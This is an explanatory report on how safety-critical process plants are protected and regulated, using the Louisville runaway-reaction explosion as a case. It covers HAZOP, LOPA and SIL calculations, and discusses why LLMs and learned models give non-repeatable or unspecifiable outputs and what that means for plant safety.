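# Engineering standards for safety-critical process plants and the adoption of non-deterministic software

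## How process plants are protected and which standards govern them

A process plant makes or converts materials in bulk by chemical, physical or nuclear processes. Examples include refineries, chemical works, power stations and drug factories. Their contents can burn, explode, poison or irradiate, and a bad batch of medicine can injure people far from the factory, so engineers design and alter these plants under written standards. These standards share the expectation that engineers will specify every safety-relevant function beforehand, verify that the plant performs it, and get the same result whenever the conditions are the same. Deterministic software fits this expectation well because it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. Plant managements are now also buying learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. Some of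 these are non-deterministic, meaning they may give different outputs for identical inputs. How much this matters depends on which of the plant's protections the software affects.

### The protections around one reactor

Many chemical reactions give off heat and go faster as they get hotter. If the reaction makes heat faster than the vessel can shed it, the temperature climbs and the reaction keeps speeding up. Engineers call this a runaway. The pressure also climbs as liquid boils and the reaction gives off gas, and without a large enough outlet the vessel bursts.

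A runaway reaction destroyed a caramel-colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, on 12 November 2024 and killed two employees. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but has no enforcement powers, reconstructs the event minute by minute in *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026). The case illustrates the layers of protection around a reactor well because nearly all of them came into play within twenty minutes.

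Protection begins with sound design, which includes keeping quantities of dangerous material small, building strong vessels, putting distance between the hazard and people, and containing spills with walls and dikes. These measures work without detecting anything or moving. But designers can only protect against what they know the process can do. Reactor 6 at Louisville was a 2,500-gallon steel vessel rated for 75 pounds per square inch (psi), and its owners did not know that the sugar syrup they heated in it could decompose, releasing heat and carbon dioxide. When the CSB later heated the same ingredients in a closed test cell, the largest release of heat began at 243°F (117°C), below the batch's set point of 300°F.

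During normal operation, the basic process control system (BPCS) keeps the plant at its operating conditions. A sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with a set point, and a valve moves to reduce the difference. On Reactor 6, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a type of industrial computer, adjusted a vent valve to hold the pressure at 12 psi and switched the heating coils between steam and cooling water. At 2:39 p.m. the vent valve shut without a command. A minute later the PLC sent a signal to open it fully, but the valve stayed shut. The temperature had not yet reached its set point, so the PLC followed its program, which did not provide for this situation, and kept feeding steam to the coils until 2:47.

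The next protection is an alarm, which helps only if the person who receives it can respond effectively in the time that remains. The Louisville plant had written safe operating limits for the reactor, and its procedures required everyone to evacuate once the reactor passed them. But the plant had no alarms at those limits, and the operators' training had not made clear how dangerous it was to exceed them. Control room staff saw the abnormal readings and tried to work out the cause. At 2:53 a maintenance technician went to the reactor with a wrench but could not turn the valve.

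A safety instrumented system (SIS) makes that decision automatically. It is a separate system of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is passed. Each protective action it performs is a safety instrumented function (SIF), and the logic is usually simple, such as closing a feed valve if the pressure exceeds a set value. Each SIF has a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands for how dependable it must be. The CSB mentions no SIS in its description of Reactor 6's equipment.

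A relief device needs no electronics. A spring-loaded valve lifts, or a thin disc bursts, when the pressure reaches a fixed value. Reactor 6 had one of each in series, both set at 75 psi. They opened at 2:54, and the pressure dropped briefly, then rose again faster than the pipe could release it. The vessel ruptured at 2:57, with the last recorded pressure at 237 psi. The CSB estimated that the relief system would have had to be four times larger to prevent the rupture. A relief device can also open too late. At T2 Laboratories in Florida in 2007, a reactor lost its cooling and four workers died. The CSB found that the disc burst too late to save the vessel.

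Emergency response limits the harm once the vessel has failed. At Louisville the control room stood 40 feet from the reactor, without blast protection, and collapsed on the two people who died. Debris and a fallen power line cut employees off from their assembly point. They did the headcount from memory and confused two men with similar-sounding names, and rescuers did not find one of the dead until ten hours later.

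### What HAZOP and LOPA are for

Two studies normally determine which of these layers a plant needs. In the first, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of designers, operators and maintenance staff looks for hazards by going through the plant section by section. They combine process parameters with guidewords to describe possible deviations ("more pressure", "no flow", "reverse flow"), then ask what could cause each one, what would follow, and what safeguards already exist.

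A HAZOP depends on what its team members know or suspect. A 2008 HAZOP at Louisville considered high pressure in the reactors. According to the CSB, the team listed vent-valve failure among the causes, and automatic cooling and pressure relief among the safeguards, but nobody listed decomposition of the sugar. The team recommended tests on two other ingredients, and in 2012 the company's tests on one product showed a sharp rise in temperature and pressure. The company then more than doubled the opening of the relief valves on the two reactors that made that product, but did not change the valves on the others. When it installed Reactor 6 in 2021, it copied the smaller relief system of an older reactor, although it had no record of the reasoning behind that design.

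Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) tests whether the protections against the scenarios found in a HAZOP are enough. Analysts multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probabilities of the independent protections against it, and compare the result with a frequency the company is willing to tolerate. In *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) gives the example of a tank that could overpressure. With the existing protections, the calculated accident frequency is about once in 833 years, against a target of once in 10,000. Adding a SIF that fails on one demand in twenty reduces it to about once in 16,700 years, which meets the target.

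Multiplying the layers' risk reductions is valid only if the layers fail independently. Analysts therefore credit the BPCS with a tenfold reduction at most, and with none if a fault in the control system started the incident, as a vent valve fault did at Louisville. Separate hardware does not guarantee independence. The cooling and relief systems on Reactor 6 were different pieces of equipment, but both were too small because nobody had known about the decomposition.

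### Random and systematic failure

Engineers classify failures as random or systematic. Random failures come from hardware wearing out or breaking. Nobody can predict when a particular pressure transmitter will fail, but a large number of similar transmitters fail at a fairly steady rate, which their owners can record and use in calculations. Systematic failures come from errors in specification, design, software or procedure. The error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur, until someone corrects it. The same runaway would have overwhelmed Reactor 6's relief system however new and well maintained it was. The vent valve's failure is harder to classify because the CSB could not determine its cause. The CSB found no deformity or obstruction in the valve and never recovered the device that positioned it.

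Engineers guard against random failure by installing spares, testing them regularly and replacing worn parts. A spare does little against systematic failure, because two controllers running the same faulty program will fail in the same way at the same time. The remedy for systematic failure is to avoid the underlying error in the first place or catch it in review and testing.

Software fails because of errors people make while specifying, writing, configuring or changing it, not because it wears out, so the standards treat its faults as systematic. This worried engineers in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace the electromechanical relays that had carried out safety logic. Lundteigen recounts that critics considered software less transparent than wiring and too easy to modify, and thought its faults could lie hidden for years until an unusual operating condition triggered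 them. The industry accepted the new technology, but only with rules about how people must work: restricted programming languages, checked tools, step-by-step documentation and independent assessment. These rules become stricter as the SIL rises. A SIL therefore sets both a numerical target for hardware and a degree of rigour against human error, because the numbers alone cannot account for every systematic fault.

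### Law, standards and company practice

Law takes precedence over the other rules that govern process plants. In the United States, the main law on chemical hazards is the process safety management (PSM) rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) introduced the rule to protect employees from accidents with highly hazardous chemicals. The current text, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations) as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to compile written information about the process, analyse its hazards by HAZOP or a comparable method, revisit the analysis at least every five years, write operating procedures, and inspect and test equipment. It also requires management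 of change (MOC), a formal review and authorisation before anyone alters the plant. The 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England had made the lack of such reviews notorious.

PSM leaves engineering decisions to the employer and applies only above set quantities of listed chemicals or flammable materials. It did not cover the Louisville factory, which had also left the Environmental Protection Agency's parallel programme in 2007 by storing less ammonia. The factory was still subject to the "general duty" clauses, which bind employers even where no specific rule applies, and to a pressure-vessel code that Kentucky had adopted as law. The CSB has urged OSHA since 2002 to extend PSM to more reactive hazards.

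The European Union's Seveso III directive of 2012, named after the Italian town that a dioxin release contaminated in 1976, also bases its requirements on the quantity of dangerous substances on site. Operators must have a policy for preventing major accidents, and those with the largest inventories must also give the authorities a safety report showing how they control the hazards. Drug factories must also follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally backed quality rules for making medicines. GMP requires manufacturers to validate their processes, which means producing documented evidence that the processes consistently do what they are meant to do. Nuclear law is the most demanding. A power reactor needs an operating licence, which the regulator grants only after examining the safety analysis.

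Functional-safety standards rank below the law. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on active electronic systems responding to a hazardous situation. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published IEC 61508 in 1998 and last revised it in 2010. It covers all sectors, but its main users are manufacturers, who follow it to develop sensors and controllers and have outside firms certify them. IEC 61511, whose current edition dates from 2016, is the version for process plants. Owners and engineering contractors follow it when they assemble certified products into a safety instrumented system (SIS) and operate that system. IEC 61513 is the related standard for nuclear plants. None of the three covers a purely mechanical relief valve.

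Companies set the remaining requirements themselves, such as detailed design rules, test intervals and the accident frequencies they will tolerate in a LOPA. OSHA may still cite an employer that meets the published standards but neglects its own stricter procedures, according to the agency's 2016 memorandum to its regional administrators, *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

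No US statute requires a chemical company to follow IEC 61511. The standard's legal relevance comes from one sentence of the PSM rule, under which employers must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP). OSHA deliberately left particular standards out of the rule. Employers may choose among published codes, trade association documents, manufacturers' recommendations and their own internal standards, and the OSHA memorandum does not rank these sources.

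Once an employer has chosen a document to follow, inspectors treat its "shall" and "should" clauses differently. If the employer departs from an applicable "shall" clause, inspectors presume a violation, and the employer has to explain why its own approach is also good practice. They don't presume a violation when the employer departs from a "should" clause, but they still look at what it did instead.

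The key documents for safety instrumented systems (SIS) are OSHA letters. OSHA (2000) told the International Society for Measurement and Control (ISA) that it regarded ISA's American standard, ANSI/ISA-S84.01, as good engineering practice. It said that an employer who adopted the standard and met all its requirements, along with the rest of PSM, would be in compliance for its SIS. OSHA declined to make the standard the only acceptable benchmark, but added that even at plants outside PSM, a seriously hazardous SIS that did not conform to it might violate the general duty clause. *OSHA endorses ISA 84 standards for use in process* reports that the agency later accepted the 2004 edition, the American version of IEC 61511.

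After an explosion killed five workers at a Formosa Plastics factory in Illinois in 2004, OSHA cited the company for failing to document that its controllers met good engineering practice, and named the ISA standard as an example of such practice. The equipment predated the standard's adoption as a national standard. Summers concludes in *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs* that age is a weak defence, because the company still had to show that it properly maintained, inspected and tested the old equipment.

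EU product law connects standards to the law more formally. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) explains that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance with EU legislation by using a "harmonised" standard, meaning one with a reference in the EU's Official Journal. Both arrangements favour established technology. An American employer with equipment that no published standard covers may write its own, but an inspector then judges whether it represents recognised and generally accepted practice, which is hard to show for a component hardly anyone has used.

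### Probabilities, and logic that must repeat itself

The probabilities in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 describe how often accidents begin and how likely equipment is to have failed when the plant needs it. They do not permit software that is right only most of the time, though newcomers sometimes read them that way. If a SIF has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, a sensor, circuit or valve will turn out to be broken about once in a hundred demands. The logic must still make the same decision whenever it receives the same pressure reading. For example, a specimen software specification that Lundteigen prints requires the program to trip the reactor on high pressure within half a second, by a two-out-of-three vote among the transmitters.

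A missed trip is equally dangerous to the people beside the reactor whether a valve stuck or a program made an error, but engineers can better estimate the chance of a stuck valve beforehand. They can count failures across thousands of similar valves, and a periodic test will expose most of the stuck ones. A program's errors occur on particular inputs, and an emergency tends to produce the very inputs that nobody tested. Classifying 99 percent of test cases correctly therefore does not justify giving a model a failure probability of 0.01 in a LOPA table.

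Plants depend on human operators, whose responses are not repeatable. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) allows for this by commonly assuming that an operator's response to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, and the trip logic acts without waiting for an operator's decision. This precedent leaves some room for non-deterministic software in the layers where engineers already assume that the response may be wrong.

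### Where the AI tools are arriving

Plants are adopting much of the new software in such places. Learned models choose set points for the basic process control system (BPCS) to save energy or raise yield. Assistants built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token, advise operators on alarms and procedures. In drug factories and elsewhere, learned models inspect camera images of the product for defects, which affects patient safety more than reactor safety.

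Engineering documents are different because an error in them can end up in any layer. If an AI tool drafts a specification with a wrong trip limit and the reviewers miss it, the SIS will have a systematic fault even though no AI runs in the plant. Myklebust and colleagues see AI as a natural fit for repetitive engineering work, such as retrieving past analyses for a hazard study, spotting conflicting assumptions, classifying equipment failures and turning specifications into machine-readable form. They expect AI inside a SIF only in rare cases. AI is already used to prepare teaching material. Lundteigen's example specification, the one with the reactor trip, includes a note that Microsoft's Copilot helped produce it.

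## What makes software non-deterministic, and which properties trouble safety engineers

Engineers who object to AI tools in a plant often call them "non-deterministic", but they may mean any of four things. The output may vary even when the input is identical, which is the strict meaning of the term. The software may have learned its behaviour from data, so nobody has a complete specification of it. Its behaviour may change after the plant puts it into service. Or a small change in input may cause a large change in output.

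The table shows how the properties combine in four pieces of software: conventional trip logic, a controller with a race condition (a timing fault between two parts of a program), a neural network that grades tablets from camera images and no longer learns, and an LLM that a vendor hosts.

| Software | Output varies on identical input | Learned without a complete specification | Changes after deployment | Small input changes can have large effects |
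|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional trip logic | No | No | Only when engineers change it | Yes, at limits the engineers chose |
| Controller with a race condition | Yes, depending on timing | No | Only when engineers change it | Yes, including small changes in timing |
| Frozen tablet grader | No | Yes | No, but the tablets and lighting may | Yes, at points nobody can list |
| Hosted LLM | Often | Yes | Yes, when the vendor updates or withdraws it | Yes, at points nobody can list |

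### How an LLM picks the next word

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model calculates from them a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of scores. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

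$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $K$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest scores. Suppose an operator's assistant has written "The operator should" and the only candidates for the next word are "isolate", "check" and "reduce", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. The probability of "isolate" rises to 87 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51 percent at a temperature of 2.

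The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. An early draw therefore affects everything that follows. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token continuations. In an agent, where the LLM's text triggers actions such as database queries, one different token can lead to a different action.

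The draw is repeatable in principle, because a pseudo-random number generator produces it from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. If the model, prompt, decoding settings and numerical environment also stay the same, the text will too. Much of the practical difficulty is in keeping the numerical environment the same.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repeatability

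As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one. A temperature of exactly zero would make the formula divide by zero, so the software instead always picks the highest-scoring token. This removes the random draw, so users commonly expect the output to repeat.

Large language models (LLMs) often give different results between runs, even with settings that should make them deterministic. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five LLMs with such settings ten times each on eight tasks. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between runs, and no model repeated its accuracy consistently on all the tasks.

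*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the variation to rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The digits lost depend on the order of addition. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

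LLMs run on graphics processors (GPUs), which add up long lists of numbers by splitting them among many cores. The way they split a list depends partly on how many requests the server is handling at once, because servers process requests from different users together in batches to save time. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the order in which the GPU adds numbers when it processes a plant's prompt.

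A common explanation was that the cores finish in varying order and add their parts in that order. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched to the last bit. A typical LLM server also returns the same outputs when it receives exactly the same set of requests. Individual users see variation because they cannot control the other requests.

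To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". This first difference was harmless, since Queens is part of the city, but the answers diverged further after it.

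Differences in the last digit usually have no effect, because they change the chosen token only when the top two scores are almost equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. This is more likely to happen at some point in a long answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that when models reason at length before answering, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

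### The fix and its price

Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of the batch. In one of the model's main operations, for example, the standard software might divide 1,000 values into four groups of 250 under one load and a different number of groups under another. The new version always uses groups of 256, so 1,000 values always become three groups of 256 and one of 232. With such changes throughout the model, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the fix.

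Developers took this up quickly. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running LLMs. The speed penalty remained a problem, and *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74 percent in the work a server could complete. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a method that sharply reduced the penalty. On two models spread over several GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. Xin, Feng and colleagues also found that, under the standard settings, changing only the load on the server changed SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

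Software labelled "deterministic" may still give different results for the same input. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define an LLM system as deterministic if, for a fixed model and installation, identical prompts and sampler states give bit-for-bit identical scores at every position. They tested this by varying the batch, the way the server split up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another popular serving program, passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, it matched in only 193 or 242 of 296 batch comparisons, depending on the underlying GPU code. Their own system runs slower than the standard modes, but it matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and a mathematical proof supports the test results.

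The phrase "fixed installation" matters to a plant that expects its equipment to last for many years. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each be perfectly repeatable and still give different results. A plant that replaces a failed server with a newer one may get different answers, and would have to repeat its tests.

A plant that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can therefore get repeatable output if it accepts some loss of speed and keeps the installation unchanged. A plant that uses a vendor's service has much less control. In its *Migration guide*, Anthropic says that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" and that its models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit the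 setting. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini does not accept a custom temperature either. A company procedure that requires "temperature zero" cannot be followed with these models, and would not have ensured repeatability with the older ones.

### A tablet grader that never varies

The tablet grader raises a different difficulty. Suppose a drug factory trains a neural network on labelled photographs, freezes it, and uses it to accept or reject each tablet on the line. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) classes such a model as static and deterministic, because it does not keep learning and always gives the same response to the same input. If the factory also keeps the hardware and batch size constant, the same photograph will get the same grade every time.

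But nobody can list the photographs that the network grades wrongly. A conventional inspection program might be required to reject any tablet narrower than 7.9 millimetres, and a reviewer can check its code against that requirement. The network might be required to reject chipped tablets, but the rule it applies is spread over its numerical weights, possibly millions of them, and a reviewer cannot check these against the requirement one by one.

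Poor practice accounts for part of this gap. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that developers widely abandoned requirements engineering, which means establishing what software must do before building it, because they assumed that machine learning was an entirely new kind of software. The factory could do better by specifying the tablet types, the lighting and the tolerable error rates. It still could not write a complete rule for what a chip looks like, which is largely why it needs a learned model.

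The grader's errors are systematic failures, and methods that count random hardware failures suit learned models even worse than ordinary software, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026). The grader's errors are also harder to correct than those in ordinary software. A programmer who finds a wrong limit can change that line and work out which other functions depend on it. A manufacturer can retrain the network to correct a misgraded photograph, but retraining adjusts weights throughout the network and may create new errors on photographs it used to grade correctly.

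### Small changes in the input

Conventional trip logic also reacts sharply to small changes. A function set to close a valve at 75 psi leaves it open at 74.9 and closes it at 75.1. Engineers accept this jump because they chose where it occurs and because a few tests on either side of the limit are good evidence of how the function behaves over the rest of the range.

A learned model has similar boundaries in places that nobody chose. Slightly dimmer lighting may move a photograph of a defect-free tablet across one of them, so a correct grade for one photograph does not guarantee a correct grade for another that looks the same to a person. The number of photographs the factory would have to test depends on the error rate it can tolerate.

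Users of LLMs can easily confuse sensitivity to small changes in the prompt with variation on identical input, because the answer changes in both cases. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures them separately. With identical prompts at temperature zero, the share of distinct outputs averaged 0.24 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. With slightly altered prompts, the shares rose to 0.57 and 0.27. A deterministic server would remove the variation between identical prompts but leave the sensitivity to wording. In a control room the sensitivity probably matters more, since two operators will rarely describe the same alarm in the same words. These shares overstate the practical difference, because they count a reworded answer as a new one even if the advice is unchanged.

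### Behaviour that changes after deployment

Adaptive models are designed to keep changing as they learn from new data. Static models can also change when the vendor replaces them. *Predictable outputs*, a page in the AI company Cohere's documentation, describes a seed that developers can use to get repeatable results, but warns that updates to the underlying model may invalidate it. A vendor may also withdraw a model. OpenAI announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several models, including gpt-5.1-codex and gpt-5.2-chat-latest. A plant that had tested a tool built on one of them would have to move to a different model and test again.

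Some changes in a model's output come from inputs that users don't see. *Dating the Model* (2026) examines one such input, the current date, which some services insert into the hidden instructions that precede a user's prompt. When the experimenters held the date constant, the model returned identical outputs on repeated runs. An engineer who repeated last month's test without knowing about the date might wrongly conclude that the model was random.

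The plant can also change while the model stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the surroundings of a safety-critical system change throughout its life. If the tablet factory switches to a supplier whose powder is slightly greyer, the frozen network will receive photographs unlike those it was trained on. A review that checks only for software changes will miss this problem.

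### A race condition without any AI

Engineers had to deal with non-deterministic software long before LLMs. For example, a controller might run two tasks at the same time, one raising a reactor's temperature set point by 5 degrees as part of a gradual warm-up and the other lowering it by 20 degrees at an operator's request. If the set point starts at 300, it should end at 285. But if both tasks read 300 before either writes its result, the second write overwrites the first. The set point then ends at 280, or at 305 if the operator's change is the one lost.

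The result of a race condition depends on timing differences of perhaps a few millionths of a second. The recorded inputs don't include that timing, just as a user's prompt to an LLM server doesn't include the other requests in the batch. The race condition may never show up in testing and then appear on a busy day.

Engineers can still specify the correct result, find the cause in the program and remove it, for instance by making one task wait for the other to finish. Many programmable controllers avoid much of the problem by reading all inputs, running the program and then setting all outputs in a fixed cycle. The tablet grader, by contrast, always gives the same output for the same input but has no complete specification. For a safety engineer, the race condition is more dangerous than the grader while it remains hidden, but easier to repair once someone finds it.

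### What repeatability is worth

Repeatability lets engineers reproduce errors. It also makes tests meaningful, because a program that passes on a given input will pass on it every time. Without it, a pass shows only that the program can give the right answer. Suppose a dangerous answer appeared as often as "New York City" did in the Feynman experiment, in eight runs out of 1,000. A tester who ran the prompt ten times would have a 92 percent chance of never seeing it.

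A repeatable output can still be wrong. The controller at Louisville was following its program when it kept heating Reactor 6, and Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their definition of determinism while producing the wrong output. Repeatability can even hide a weakness. At temperature zero with the fix, all 1,000 answers agree, so the tester cannot tell that another answer scored almost as high. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference altogether, arguing that the spread of possible outputs is valuable in itself. That goes too far for a trip function, which has to act the same way every time, but the spread is useful to someone deciding how far to trust an assistant.

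The guarantee covers only inputs identical to those tested, and these seldom recur in a plant. Two photographs of the same tablet differ in thousands of pixels. A test on one photograph therefore has little value unless the model gives similar results for similar photographs.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, conclude that asking whether two runs give identical outputs is the "wrong starting point" for regulated software development, because two differently written programs may both meet the requirement. They propose letting the LLM's work vary within a bounded step, then requiring the result to pass a fixed check, such as a set of tests, a rule or a human approval, before it goes further. This approach relies on the check, so it works well where people can state the acceptance conditions in advance, as with code that must pass defined tests.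 It helps much less with an assistant's free-text advice during an emergency, when the operator is the only check and has little time.

Others regard repeatability as a necessary minimum, because without it nobody can properly investigate a failure or audit a decision. A draft EU rule for drug factories also depends on whether identical inputs give identical outputs. Investigators would like to rerun software as the CSB reran the Louisville ingredients in its test cell, ideally changing one input at a time to see which mattered. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for such reruns of AI agents. It reports that when identical requests were re-sent to a hosted model with the same seed, none of the four comparable calls reproduced the original answer. On a server the researchers controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny.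 The service may also have discarded the seed without notice, but an investigator would still be unable to reproduce the answer.

Mandl and colleagues answer that an audit needs good records more than an exact replay. Their system would store the starting state, the steps the LLM took, the result of the check and the state that followed. These records would show what the tool advised and who accepted the advice. Even a repeatable tool needs them because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed does not stop a database or web page from changing, so a replay has to start from the documents and tool results the model originally received.

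Records alone cannot show what the tool would have advised if an alarm had been worded differently. Investigators can estimate this for a non-deterministic model by running the altered prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears. This works only while the model is available. If an investigation begins months after an accident, the vendor may have retired the model, which could be a bigger obstacle than the randomness of its output.

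## How a safety function is specified, calculated and verified

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 organise the work on a safety function as a lifecycle, from the plant's concept to its dismantling. The IEC 61508 lifecycle has 16 phases, and IEC 61511 has a similar sequence. Lundteigen sorts the phases into four groups: risk analysis and requirements, design and installation, planning, and operation (including maintenance and modifications). The plant owner is responsible for every phase but often contracts the early ones to an engineering company. Operation can last 30 years or more, so the people who test a safety function late in its life may never have met its designers and depend on what the designers wrote down.

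The following example uses an invented reactor and illustrative figures. Operators feed a reactant slowly into a vessel, where it reacts and gives off heat, and cooling water carries the heat away. If the cooling fails while the feed continues, the reaction can run away and burst the vessel.

### From the hazard study to a required SIL

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) team examines the cooling circuit, combines the parameter "flow" with the guide word "no", and records a runaway reaction as the consequence. The team finds two existing protections: an alarm that prompts the operator to stop the feed, and a relief valve. The layer of protection analysis (LOPA) then quantifies the scenario's risk.

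| Step in the illustrative LOPA | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss of cooling that would start a runaway | 0.1 per year |
| Alarm and operator response fail | 1 time in 10 |
| Relief valve fails | 1 time in 100 |
| Frequency of a burst vessel with these protections | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year |
| Frequency the company will tolerate | 0.000002 per year |
| Required probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a new safety function | 0.000002 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.02 |

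The new safety instrumented function (SIF) may fail no more than once in 50 demands. Engineers also express this as a risk reduction factor of 50, which is one divided by the PFD. IEC 61508 then assigns the safety integrity level (SIL) by band:

| SIL | Average PFD, for functions with few demands | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
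| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

These bands apply to functions that the plant needs about once a year or less. For functions used more often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 4 is rare enough that some industries exclude it as unrealistic, though railway signalling relies on it.

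A PFD of 0.02 falls in SIL 1, but the specification has to state the required PFD as well as the SIL. SIL 1 also includes PFDs just under 0.1, at which the vessel would burst almost once in 100,000 years, about five times the tolerable frequency.

The result also depends heavily on the credit given to the other protections. If the runaway develops too fast for an operator to respond, the alarm gets no credit, the required PFD drops to 0.002 and the function becomes SIL 2. If instead the relief valve is too small for the reaction, as it was at Louisville, the required PFD is 0.0002, which is SIL 3. Where the protections are not independent, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) recommends methods such as fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

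### Writing down what the function must do

Engineers next write the safety requirements specification (SRS), which collects everything the designers and testers need to know about each function. IEC 61511 lists more than two dozen items for it. For the reactor, the main entries might read as follows:

- The safe state is a closed feed valve.
- The function trips when the pressure reaches 50 psi, well below the relief valve's setting of 75.
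- The valve must close within a stated number of seconds.
- Loss of power closes the valve.
- After a trip, the valve stays closed until an operator resets the function.
- An invalid pressure signal counts as a high reading.
- Maintenance staff test the whole function every 12 months.

The specification also limits how often the function may trip without cause. Engineers class such a trip as a safe failure, but Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, notes that unplanned stops and restarts of a large plant also introduce risks.

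An error at this stage carries through to every later stage. Closing the feed valve stops the runaway only if the vessel contains little unreacted material. If the operators have fed the reactant too quickly and it has accumulated, the reaction can run away after the valve closes, and the SIF will have failed even though every part of it worked. Failure rates don't cover this mistake, so people have to find it by understanding the chemistry.

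### Calculating the probability of failure

A safety function is idle nearly all the time, so if its valve seizes, nobody may notice until the next test or emergency. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and the calculation concerns how long such failures stay hidden.

Suppose they occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, and staff test the function at intervals of $\tau$. Just after a test, the chance that the function is in a failed state is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line, as $\lambda t$, until the next test. Its average over the interval is the PFDavg:

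$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

The factor of one half appears because a failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. The approximation holds while $\lambda\tau$ is below about 0.1.

The reactor's function might have one pressure transmitter, one controller and one valve, with 0.5, 0.1 and 1.4 dangerous undetected failures per million hours. A dangerous failure of any one of them disables the function, so the rates add up to 2 per million hours. With testing once a year, or every 8,760 hours, the PFDavg is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0088, which meets the target of 0.02. Testing every two years would give 0.0175, which narrowly meets the target, and testing every three years would give 0.026, which doesn't.

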